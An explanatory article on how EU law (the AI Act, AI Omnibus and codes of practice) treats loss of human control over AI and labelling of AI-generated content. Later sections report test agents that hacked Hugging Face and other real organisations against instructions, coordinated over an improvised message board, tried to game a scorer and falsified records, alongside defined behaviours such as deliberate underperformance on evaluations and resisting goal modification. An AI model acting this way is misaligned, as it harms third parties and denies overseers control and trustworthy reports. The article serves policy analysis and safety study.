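# Loss of human control over AI and the labelling of AI-generated content in European Union policy

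## The EU's AI law and the bodies that make and enforce it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce this risk. Because people may be unable to tell whether a text, picture, voice or video came from a machine, the Act also requires companies to put machine-readable signals in AI-generated content (marking) and, in some cases, to add a notice that people can see or hear (labelling). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) covers both concerns. The Commission issued this statement on 3 August 2026, the day after officials gained the power to enforce these rules.

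The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's online register of legislation, it was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July 2024. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without needing a national law to implement it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a general guide to the Act, explains that the rules apply to anyone, inside or outside the EU, who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. This includes American and Chinese developers. The Act does not cover systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

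### Who makes the law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces part of the EU's AI legislation. Its proposals go to the European Parliament, whose members are elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the national governments. The Parliament and the Council amend a proposal and must agree on a single text before it becomes law. The European Council, which is separate from the Council of the EU, brings together the heads of state or government, who set the EU's general direction but pass no legislation.

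All four institutions had a role in the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* begins in October 2020, when the European Council asked the Commission for, among other things, a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI systems. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The Council settled its negotiating position in December 2022, and its negotiators and Parliament's reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024.

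Lawmakers then amended the Act before most of it had begun to apply. The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and Council completed them in under eight months. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally called the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk systems, but it also added two bans and gave the Commission more supervisory work. Members of the European Parliament backed the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

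Parliament also adopts own-initiative resolutions, which newspapers sometimes report as if they were law. These resolutions record what a majority of members want and may call on the Commission to propose legislation, but they don't bind the Commission or any company. Parliament's vote on the AI Omnibus was instead a *legislative* resolution, which is a formal step in passing a law.

### How the Act is built

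Most of the Act sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring, the manipulation of people through subliminal techniques, emotion recognition at work or in schools (with exceptions for medical and safety reasons) and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Since 2 December 2026 the list has also covered AI systems that generate sexual or intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider whose system was not meant for such output still breaks the ban if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it.

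High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. A system can fall into this category either because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, evaluating students and certain police work. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer has to show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and human oversight, meaning that a person can monitor, interrupt or overrule the system in use.

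Article 50 sets the transparency duties for chatbots, systems that generate content, and people who publish deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The duties' stated purpose is to counter misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Most other AI systems are subject to no duties beyond existing law.

The law covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter because they can perform many different tasks and so can't be classified by a single use. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most capable models also count as posing systemic risk, which means large-scale harm arising from their capabilities. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.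 A developer can ask the Commission to set the presumption aside, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks. The Commission's guide lists models that "escape human control" as one example, along with chemical, biological and nuclear attacks and large cyberattacks.

The Act therefore covers loss of control and content labelling in different parts, and the rules apply to different things. A small image generator must mark its pictures even if nobody suspects it could escape its developers' control, while a model with systemic risk must undergo a risk assessment whether or not its output is published.

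### Provider, deployer, model and system

Duties under the Act depend on a few definitions in *Article 3*, the Act's list of terms, which the European Commission reproduces online. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a deepfake of a friend as a private joke is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer. In the Commission's example of a CV-screening tool, the company that develops the tool is the provider, and a bank that screens applicants with it is the deployer.

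The AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own. Roughly, the model is the trained core and the system is the product that people use, but the Act's boundary between them is ambiguous enough to leave companies unsure which obligations are theirs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a working definition to address this, though it has no legal force. Under this definition, a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A company that retrains another firm's model therefore changes the model, while a company that only puts a filter on the outputs changes the system.

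In some cases it is easy to tell which duties a company has. Anthropic trains the Claude models and runs the Claude chatbot, so it is a provider of both a model and a system and has both sets of duties. A travel agency that builds a booking assistant on another company's model is the provider of a system only. It must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, while the model's developer remains responsible for assessing systemic risk.

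The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. In its published answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has some form of interface, which makes it a system as well. It concludes that the existing definitions are sufficient and that the rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission says "typically" because people use the word "agent" for quite different kinds of software.

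### Who enforces it

The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, and the Act's references to the AI Office are legally references to the Commission. According to lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, writing in WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same lawyers find it difficult to predict how the AI Office will use these powers. Several European bodies, including the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, have called for strong enforcement, while the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its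 preferred first tool.

The AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share supervision of AI systems. The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group provides both. The Office also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. National authorities supervise these and all remaining systems, except those of the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor covers. The maximum fine for breaching the transparency duties is the same as for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. For prohibited practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

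Enforcement of the rules on AI-generated content can therefore be split between the AI Office and a national authority. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider. If a political consultancy makes a deepfake with a video generator whose developer also built the underlying model, the AI Office checks whether the developer marked the video, while a national authority checks whether the consultancy labelled it. The European Commission acknowledged in its August statement that enforcement would depend on member states designating such authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

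The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, and the Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts, advise the enforcers. The Commission can also use laws other than the AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, into the social network X over sexualised images linked to its AI tool Grok.

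### What signing a code of practice does

The Act states many duties in general terms, and voluntary codes of practice fill in the detail. Each code sets out one accepted way of meeting duties in the Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates to 10 July 2025, has a Safety and Security chapter (the Safety Code) that deals with systemic risks, including loss of control. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Content Code) followed in June 2026 and covers marking and labelling. The Commission's first list of signatories to the Content Code included more than 180 organisations.

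A company that signs either code gets a recognised way to show that it complies. The Commission and the AI Board have judged both codes adequate for that purpose, and the Commission promises signatories of the general-purpose code less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show compliance in its own way. For the Content Code, Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) says that organisations choosing other methods must be able to demonstrate that these meet Article 50. Signatories of the general-purpose code also get regular access to the regulator. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes the fourth meeting of a signatory taskforce, in July 2026, at which the AI Office explained how it interprets individual measures of the code.

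Signing a code does not create a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume compliance unless something shows otherwise. That benefit comes from following a harmonised standard, a technical specification from Europe's official standards bodies. A signatory can therefore still break the law, and the AI Office can still investigate it. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council stated that the codes "have limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. For that reason, they abolished the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. If it found a code on marking and labelling inadequate, it could impose common rules instead.

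### The timetable

The duties take effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the AI Omnibus into account. The 2027 date for older models comes from Wilson Sonsini's summary.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions apply |
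| 2 August 2025 | Duties apply to providers of general-purpose models released from this date on |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the model duties; transparency duties for AI-generated content apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Extra time for marking ends; the two new prohibitions apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
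| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers of general-purpose AI models had legal duties but could not be fined for neglecting them. Under the clause reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the chapter on these models applied from 2 August 2025, but Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine providers, did not.

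The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies would follow were late and many national authorities were not ready. The Commission had requested the standards from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, but they missed their deadline of August 2025. The postponed rules include the requirement for human oversight. Developers of the most capable models must already address the risk of losing control of them, but until December 2027 a bank that screens job applicants with AI has no duty under the Act to put a person in charge of overseeing the tool. Even then, the rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, except that public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

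Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 received a much shorter extension, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output. The adopted AI Omnibus provides for these four months, but the Council of the EU's timeline gives three. The extension covered only machine-readable marking, so the duty to label deepfakes applied from August. Since the December deadline, old and new generative systems have had the same marking duty. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), which the Irish law firm published the day after the deadline, confirms that the transitional period is over.

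## What "loss of control" means in EU documents

The AI Act doesn't define loss of control. Developers use the definition in the voluntary Safety Code of 2025. The concern had appeared in EU documents since 2016 and changed considerably before the Code defined it.

### From robots to models

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux put forward a draft report on robotics for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), said that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades. If nobody prepared for this, it could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps even humanity's ability to ensure its own survival. CNNMoney (2016) quoted the passage in a story about making robots pay taxes, but Parliament never adopted it. The European Parliament's final resolution,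 *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), keeps only the claim that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

Members removed the prediction but added a demand that the draft's general principles had lacked. They considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". They didn't explain what would count as a failure of control. They came closest in an annex, where a proposed charter for robotics engineers describes reversibility, the ability to undo a machine's last action or series of actions, as a necessary condition of controllability. Under a model licence in the same annex, designers should include kill switches and, as a separate item, make sure that robots are identifiable as robots when they interact with people. Parliament was therefore already asking for both control and disclosure in 2017, but it didn't derive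 one from the other.

The resolution was mostly about physical robots and who pays when they cause damage. Parliament's proposed definition of a "smart robot" required at least a minor physical support, which would have excluded a chatbot.

In May 2022, Parliament adopted a much broader resolution on AI by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), covers industrial competition, mass surveillance, research funding and autonomous weapons. It calls for a human-centred approach and for human oversight and decision-making in healthcare, but doesn't mention people losing control of an AI model. Members wanted the strictness of the rules to depend on the risk of each *use* of AI, as it does in most of the AI Act.

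The concern returned when lawmakers addressed general-purpose models. *Recital 110*, as reproduced by the European Commission, says that international work had drawn attention to risks from intentional misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. The recital also lists the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, and includes a model's autonomy and access to tools among the conditions that influence systemic risk. A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties.

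The 2017 charter treated control largely as an engineering problem, to be solved with kill switches and undo functions. Recital 110 ties control to the goals a model develops through training, which a developer cannot install as a component.

### The definition in the Safety Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines loss of control as the risk that people will lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Every signatory must consider this risk and three others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

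Directing a model means giving it instructions that it follows. Modifying it means changing how it behaves, usually by training it further, and shutting it down means stopping it from running. Because the definition joins these with "or", losing the ability to do any one of them counts as loss of control. For example, a developer might be able to switch off a model but not change its behaviour through retraining, or might find retraining easy but be unable to shut down copies running on other people's servers.

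The word "reliably" makes the definition broader. A model that follows instructions 99 times out of 100 is not under reliable direction if the remaining case involves deleting a hospital's records. The definition doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or specify which humans it refers to. It makes most sense if it refers to the people responsible for the model. Otherwise, a chatbot that refuses to tell a user how to build a bomb, as its developer intended, would count as a failure of human direction. It is less clear whether theft counts, because if thieves copy a model, its developer loses control of that copy but humans still direct it.

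The definition then lists possible sources of such risks. These are warning signs and possible causes, but they aren't part of the test itself, since a model could mislead its users while its developer was still able to correct it. Elsewhere, the appendix divides the sources of systemic risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and circumstances such as access to tools.

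Several of the listed sources of loss of control are model capabilities. Self-reasoning is a model's ability to reason about itself and its environment, including recognising that it is under evaluation. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will produce misleading test results. Self-replication is a model's ability to make copies of itself, so that stopping one copy no longer stops the model. A self-improving model increases its own abilities, so an assessment that was accurate a month earlier may no longer be accurate. A model that autonomously creates or improves other AI poses a similar problem, because the resulting AI may not have been assessed.

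Others are propensities. A model is misaligned with human intent if it pursues something other than what people asked for, such as when a programming agent changes the tests so that faulty code passes. It can follow its instructions exactly and still be misaligned with human values. The drafters give disregard for fundamental rights as an example. Resistance to goal modification means acting to preserve current aims when people try to change them, for instance by behaving during retraining as though the change had worked. The general list of propensities includes only *harmful* resistance, which seems sensible because developers want a model to resist a stranger who tries to talk it out of its safety rules. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what the task needs.

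The appendix lists deception as both a capability and a propensity. The glossary defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. This definition requires showing only what the model did and what people came to believe as a result, not that the model is conscious or means harm.

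The definition sets no minimum level or duration of harm. Difficulty of reversal is only a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks, so a risk can qualify without it. Three other characteristics are essential. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale among those who build on or use the model. The drafters say signatories should resolve doubts about the appendix by considering the probability and severity of harm. A trivial lapse may therefore fit the definition of loss of control but fall well short of a systemic risk.

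### Wider and narrower definitions

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries, defines loss of control much more narrowly. At least one general-purpose AI system must be operating "outside of anyone's control", and people must have "no clear path to regaining control". Yoshua Bengio led that report and also chaired one of the working groups behind the Safety Code, so a lack of contact between the two groups of experts doesn't explain the difference.

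Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions using past events. In one, an AI system cheated to get a high test score. In another, a coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The researchers concluded that the Safety Code's definition arguably covers such events, because people couldn't reliably direct the system, but the international report's definition does not, because people regained control easily.

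Stix and colleagues then proposed grading loss of control by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The lowest grade, "deviation", causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as with human extinction. They separated the first two grades using a threshold from a US government assessment of national risks, which is about $1.4 billion in economic losses after adjusting for inflation.

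The last column of the table below applies Stix and colleagues' criteria to four events. They discuss the first two, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Event | Safety Code | International AI Safety Report | Grade under Stix and colleagues' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model cheats to raise its test score | Arguably covered | Not covered | Deviation |
| A coding agent wipes a database against instructions | Arguably covered | Not covered | Deviation |
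| A model spreads to outside servers and causes $50 billion of damage before engineers contain it | Covered | Unclear | Bounded |
| AI systems that nobody can stop cause human extinction | Covered | Covered | Strict |

It is unclear whether the third event meets the international report's definition, because a path to regaining control might exist but be slow, costly and uncertain. Stix and colleagues point out that the definition's wording doesn't settle such cases.

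Stix and colleagues based their grades on a small body of evidence. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used the same dollar estimate to measure severity and persistence, so every scenario gets the same score on both scales, and the graph doesn't show the difference between a short catastrophe and a moderate harm that nobody can end. The grades are more useful for describing scenarios than for measuring them, and Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries between them as inexact.

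When researchers describe loss of control in detail, as in the 12 scenarios, they describe disasters. The least costly scenario involves about $30 billion in damage, so none is a mere deviation, and four end in human extinction. The Safety Code's sentence can also cover a brief problem at one software company. Stix and colleagues worry that calling minor events "loss of control" will make people sceptical of the real threat. The wider wording is useful in a document about risk assessment, though, because developers can learn from small failures while they can still correct them.

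### Why human oversight is a separate requirement

Human oversight and loss of control are related, but they are not simple opposites. The Safety Code lists the level of human oversight among the circumstances that can contribute to systemic risk. But the AI Act's oversight requirement applies to different things and at a different time.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, while they are in use. The provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and decide to disregard or reverse that output. This person must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts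 on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. These rules aim to protect the health, safety and rights of people the system may affect.

Oversight can fail without any loss of control. If a bank employee approves every rejection a screening tool recommends without reading the applications, nobody is meaningfully overseeing the tool, but the bank could still switch it off at any moment. Article 14 calls this habit automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address two of its causes, design and context. For example, a provider can warn the employee about over-reliance but has no say in how many applications the bank expects the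 employee to process in an hour.

Loss of control can also occur where Article 14 does not apply. If a model copied itself out of its developer's computers before release, there would be no high-risk system in use and no job applicant to protect. A stop button on a recruitment tool would not affect the copy. The rules on models with systemic risk cover that danger.

### Four borderline cases

If a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, but its developer can still correct it or take it offline, the error is an ordinary malfunction and not a loss of control, however serious the consequences for the patient. On a very literal reading, the developer failed to "reliably direct" the model, because it wanted accurate answers and didn't get one. But that reading would turn every software error into a loss of control. The Safety Code lists false output and poor reliability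 as possible sources of systemic risk, but not as sources of loss of control.

Under the Safety Code's definition, loss of control depends on whether people can still correct a fault or stop the system, not on the fault's cause alone. Stix and colleagues argue that "pure malfunctions", which involve no misaligned aims, could set off a loss of control in a highly capable future system.

**A criminal directs an agent.** If an AI agent breaks into a company's network on someone's orders, it is under that person's control. The international report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" clearly excludes this case. Recital 110 also distinguishes intentional misuse from unintended problems of control. Under the Safety Code, the attack would count as cyber offence if it were large and sophisticated enough.

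One event can still involve both. The criminal might tell the agent to copy itself across the network and later find that it no longer responds to commands. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) notes in its literature review that loss of control can be intentional and can happen with human help. An investigator would then have to establish who started the attack and who, if anyone, could still have stopped it.

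If an agent leaves its test environment and its developers stop it within hours, the incident does not count as loss of control under the international report's definition, because there was a clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues' criteria would classify it as a deviation unless the damage was enormous. Such cases are no longer hypothetical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each disclosed unsanctioned actions by agents during testing in July 2026.

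The Safety Code's wording fits better. For some hours the developers couldn't reliably direct the agent. They could evidently shut it down, but whether they could do so reliably depends on how they did it. If an automatic safeguard stopped the agent, that is some evidence of control, but if an engineer happened to notice unusual traffic, they may just have been lucky. Because the definition concerns risks, the episode is relevant even to someone who wouldn't call it a loss of control. The Safety Code uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and an escape that did no serious harm could qualify.

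**A public body can no longer work without its AI.** In a hypothetical benefits agency, AI has processed claims for ten years, and the staff who knew how to do the work by hand have left. The agency can still instruct the system, have its supplier change it and, in principle, turn it off. But it will never turn it off, because thousands of people would be left without money.

Many of Finland's critical digital services also rely on private and often foreign companies, according to a report covered in *Tutkijat varoittavat Suomea tekoälyriippuvuudesta* (Jarmala, 2026). An agency that relies on such a company has lost some of its own control, but the company may still have a great deal of control.

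The Safety Code's definition doesn't fit the benefits agency well, because all the sources it lists concern a model's own abilities and behaviour, and the agency's model has only worked as it should. Some researchers would still include the case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish *active* loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They also describe work on gradual disempowerment, in which society's growing dependence on AI erodes human influence over many years. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because its nature is uncertain. A developer applying the Safety Code could still examine such dependence as a risk to critical sectors, which the appendix lists separately from loss of control.

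### How officials use the term

The Commission's press release announcing the general-purpose code in July 2025 used wording close to the Safety Code's. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the release as referring to "risks related to loss of control over the model", alongside risks to fundamental rights and lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons.

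On 25 August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, spoke about the risk to Yle, Finland's public broadcaster. *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026), a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, paraphrases her as saying that the EU ranks a loss of human control over AI among the most serious security risks. Anadolu's Turkish version, *AB, yapay zekanın insan kontrolünden çıkmasını ciddi güvenlik riski görüyor*, opens with the same claim but then says she described it as *the* most serious security threat from AI. She is calmer in the direct quotations. "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she told Yle, adding that the EU had taken the risk into account and must continue to do so.

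Virkkunen did not estimate how likely the risk is, and these reports include no definition from her. Her insistence that humans must keep ultimate control is closer to Parliament's general demand of 2017 than to the Safety Code's test. But the remedy she described is the current one, in which developers assess their models continuously, including after release.

In October 2026 she said the existing rules were adequate to deal with "rogue" agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Neither recital 110 nor the Safety Code's definition uses that word. In ordinary speech it could describe an agent that evades its developers, one that wipes a database by mistake or one sent by a criminal to attack a bank, and EU law treats these as different problems.

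## The incidents and research behind the concern

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Two first-hand accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, had access to the agents' written reasoning, and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July.

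### What the agents did

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. Agents were told that using any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

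Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't offer a way in. OpenAI found afterwards that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on tasks like these looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal service they all used to download software. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

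The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

The agents' apparent motive was to score well on the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions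 to the tasks, but it also describes agents continuing the attack because of the scorer. The break-in gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they obtained the flag. An agent could have got a perfect score by simply submitting the flag.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, but took part anyway. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined it. One agent held back because it had no authority to attack a real company, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few refused outright.

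The attack had largely died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process shut them down, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 19 July, OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual activity. The team began stopping the test runs and, on 20 July, traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and delayed some of its training runs.

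OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board during training in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp what this meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the first message board, and testing resumed. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

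The outside investigators agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards or the later break-in to its own network, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the research model themselves. Because there was far too much material to read, they delegated most of the analysis of about 1,300 transcripts to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are more reliable than their account of motives.

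### Was it a loss of control?

By the Safety Code's definition, which concerns the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, OpenAI could clearly no longer direct its agents reliably. It had told them to work alone, stay offline and use only one specified weakness, and for days hundreds of them ignored all three limits. Even if the agents were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, a passing score, they used methods that their instructions ruled out, and a developer can't reliably direct agents that follow instructions only when it is convenient.

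There is no sign that OpenAI lost the ability to modify the model. It kept the weights and reports no resistance to retraining. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such records to decide what needs correcting. But all the examples they found were small trials, and when the agents reasoned about tampering with records, they considered the automated scorer rather than human readers.

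Whether OpenAI could reliably shut the agents down is harder to judge. It stopped the runs once it understood what was happening and doesn't report that any agent prevented it from doing so, which suggests it could have shut them down at any time. But by then the agents had been using the rebuilt message board for 11 days, and nobody had stopped them because nobody knew there was a reason to. The Safety Code doesn't specify whether an ability counts as reliable when the company that has it can't tell that it is needed.

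The July incident therefore meets the definition through the failure of direction alone. It doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's narrower definition, because OpenAI regained control. Whether the AI Act applied to tests of an unreleased model is a separate legal question.

### What Anthropic and Meta disclosed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on three occasions a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All three happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

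In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

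In July, Anthropic considered these cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September after a longer study, which also found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

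Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own models, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. It also concedes that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Claims about the motives of OpenAI's agents call for the same caution, because investigators inferred those motives largely from the agents' written reasoning.

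On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. A Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement that Willison reproduces in his blog post *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's one therefore involve the same contractor and much the same mistake, so they aren't five independent discoveries.

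Fixing that mistake wouldn't have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

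### What the research supports

Researchers had been testing AI models for properties that could contribute to loss of control since well before July. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 of these studies in October, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They chose eight properties that theorists regard as contributing to loss of control and assessed how good the evidence was that AI models have each one. Three authors independently rated every study on whether it measured the property it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

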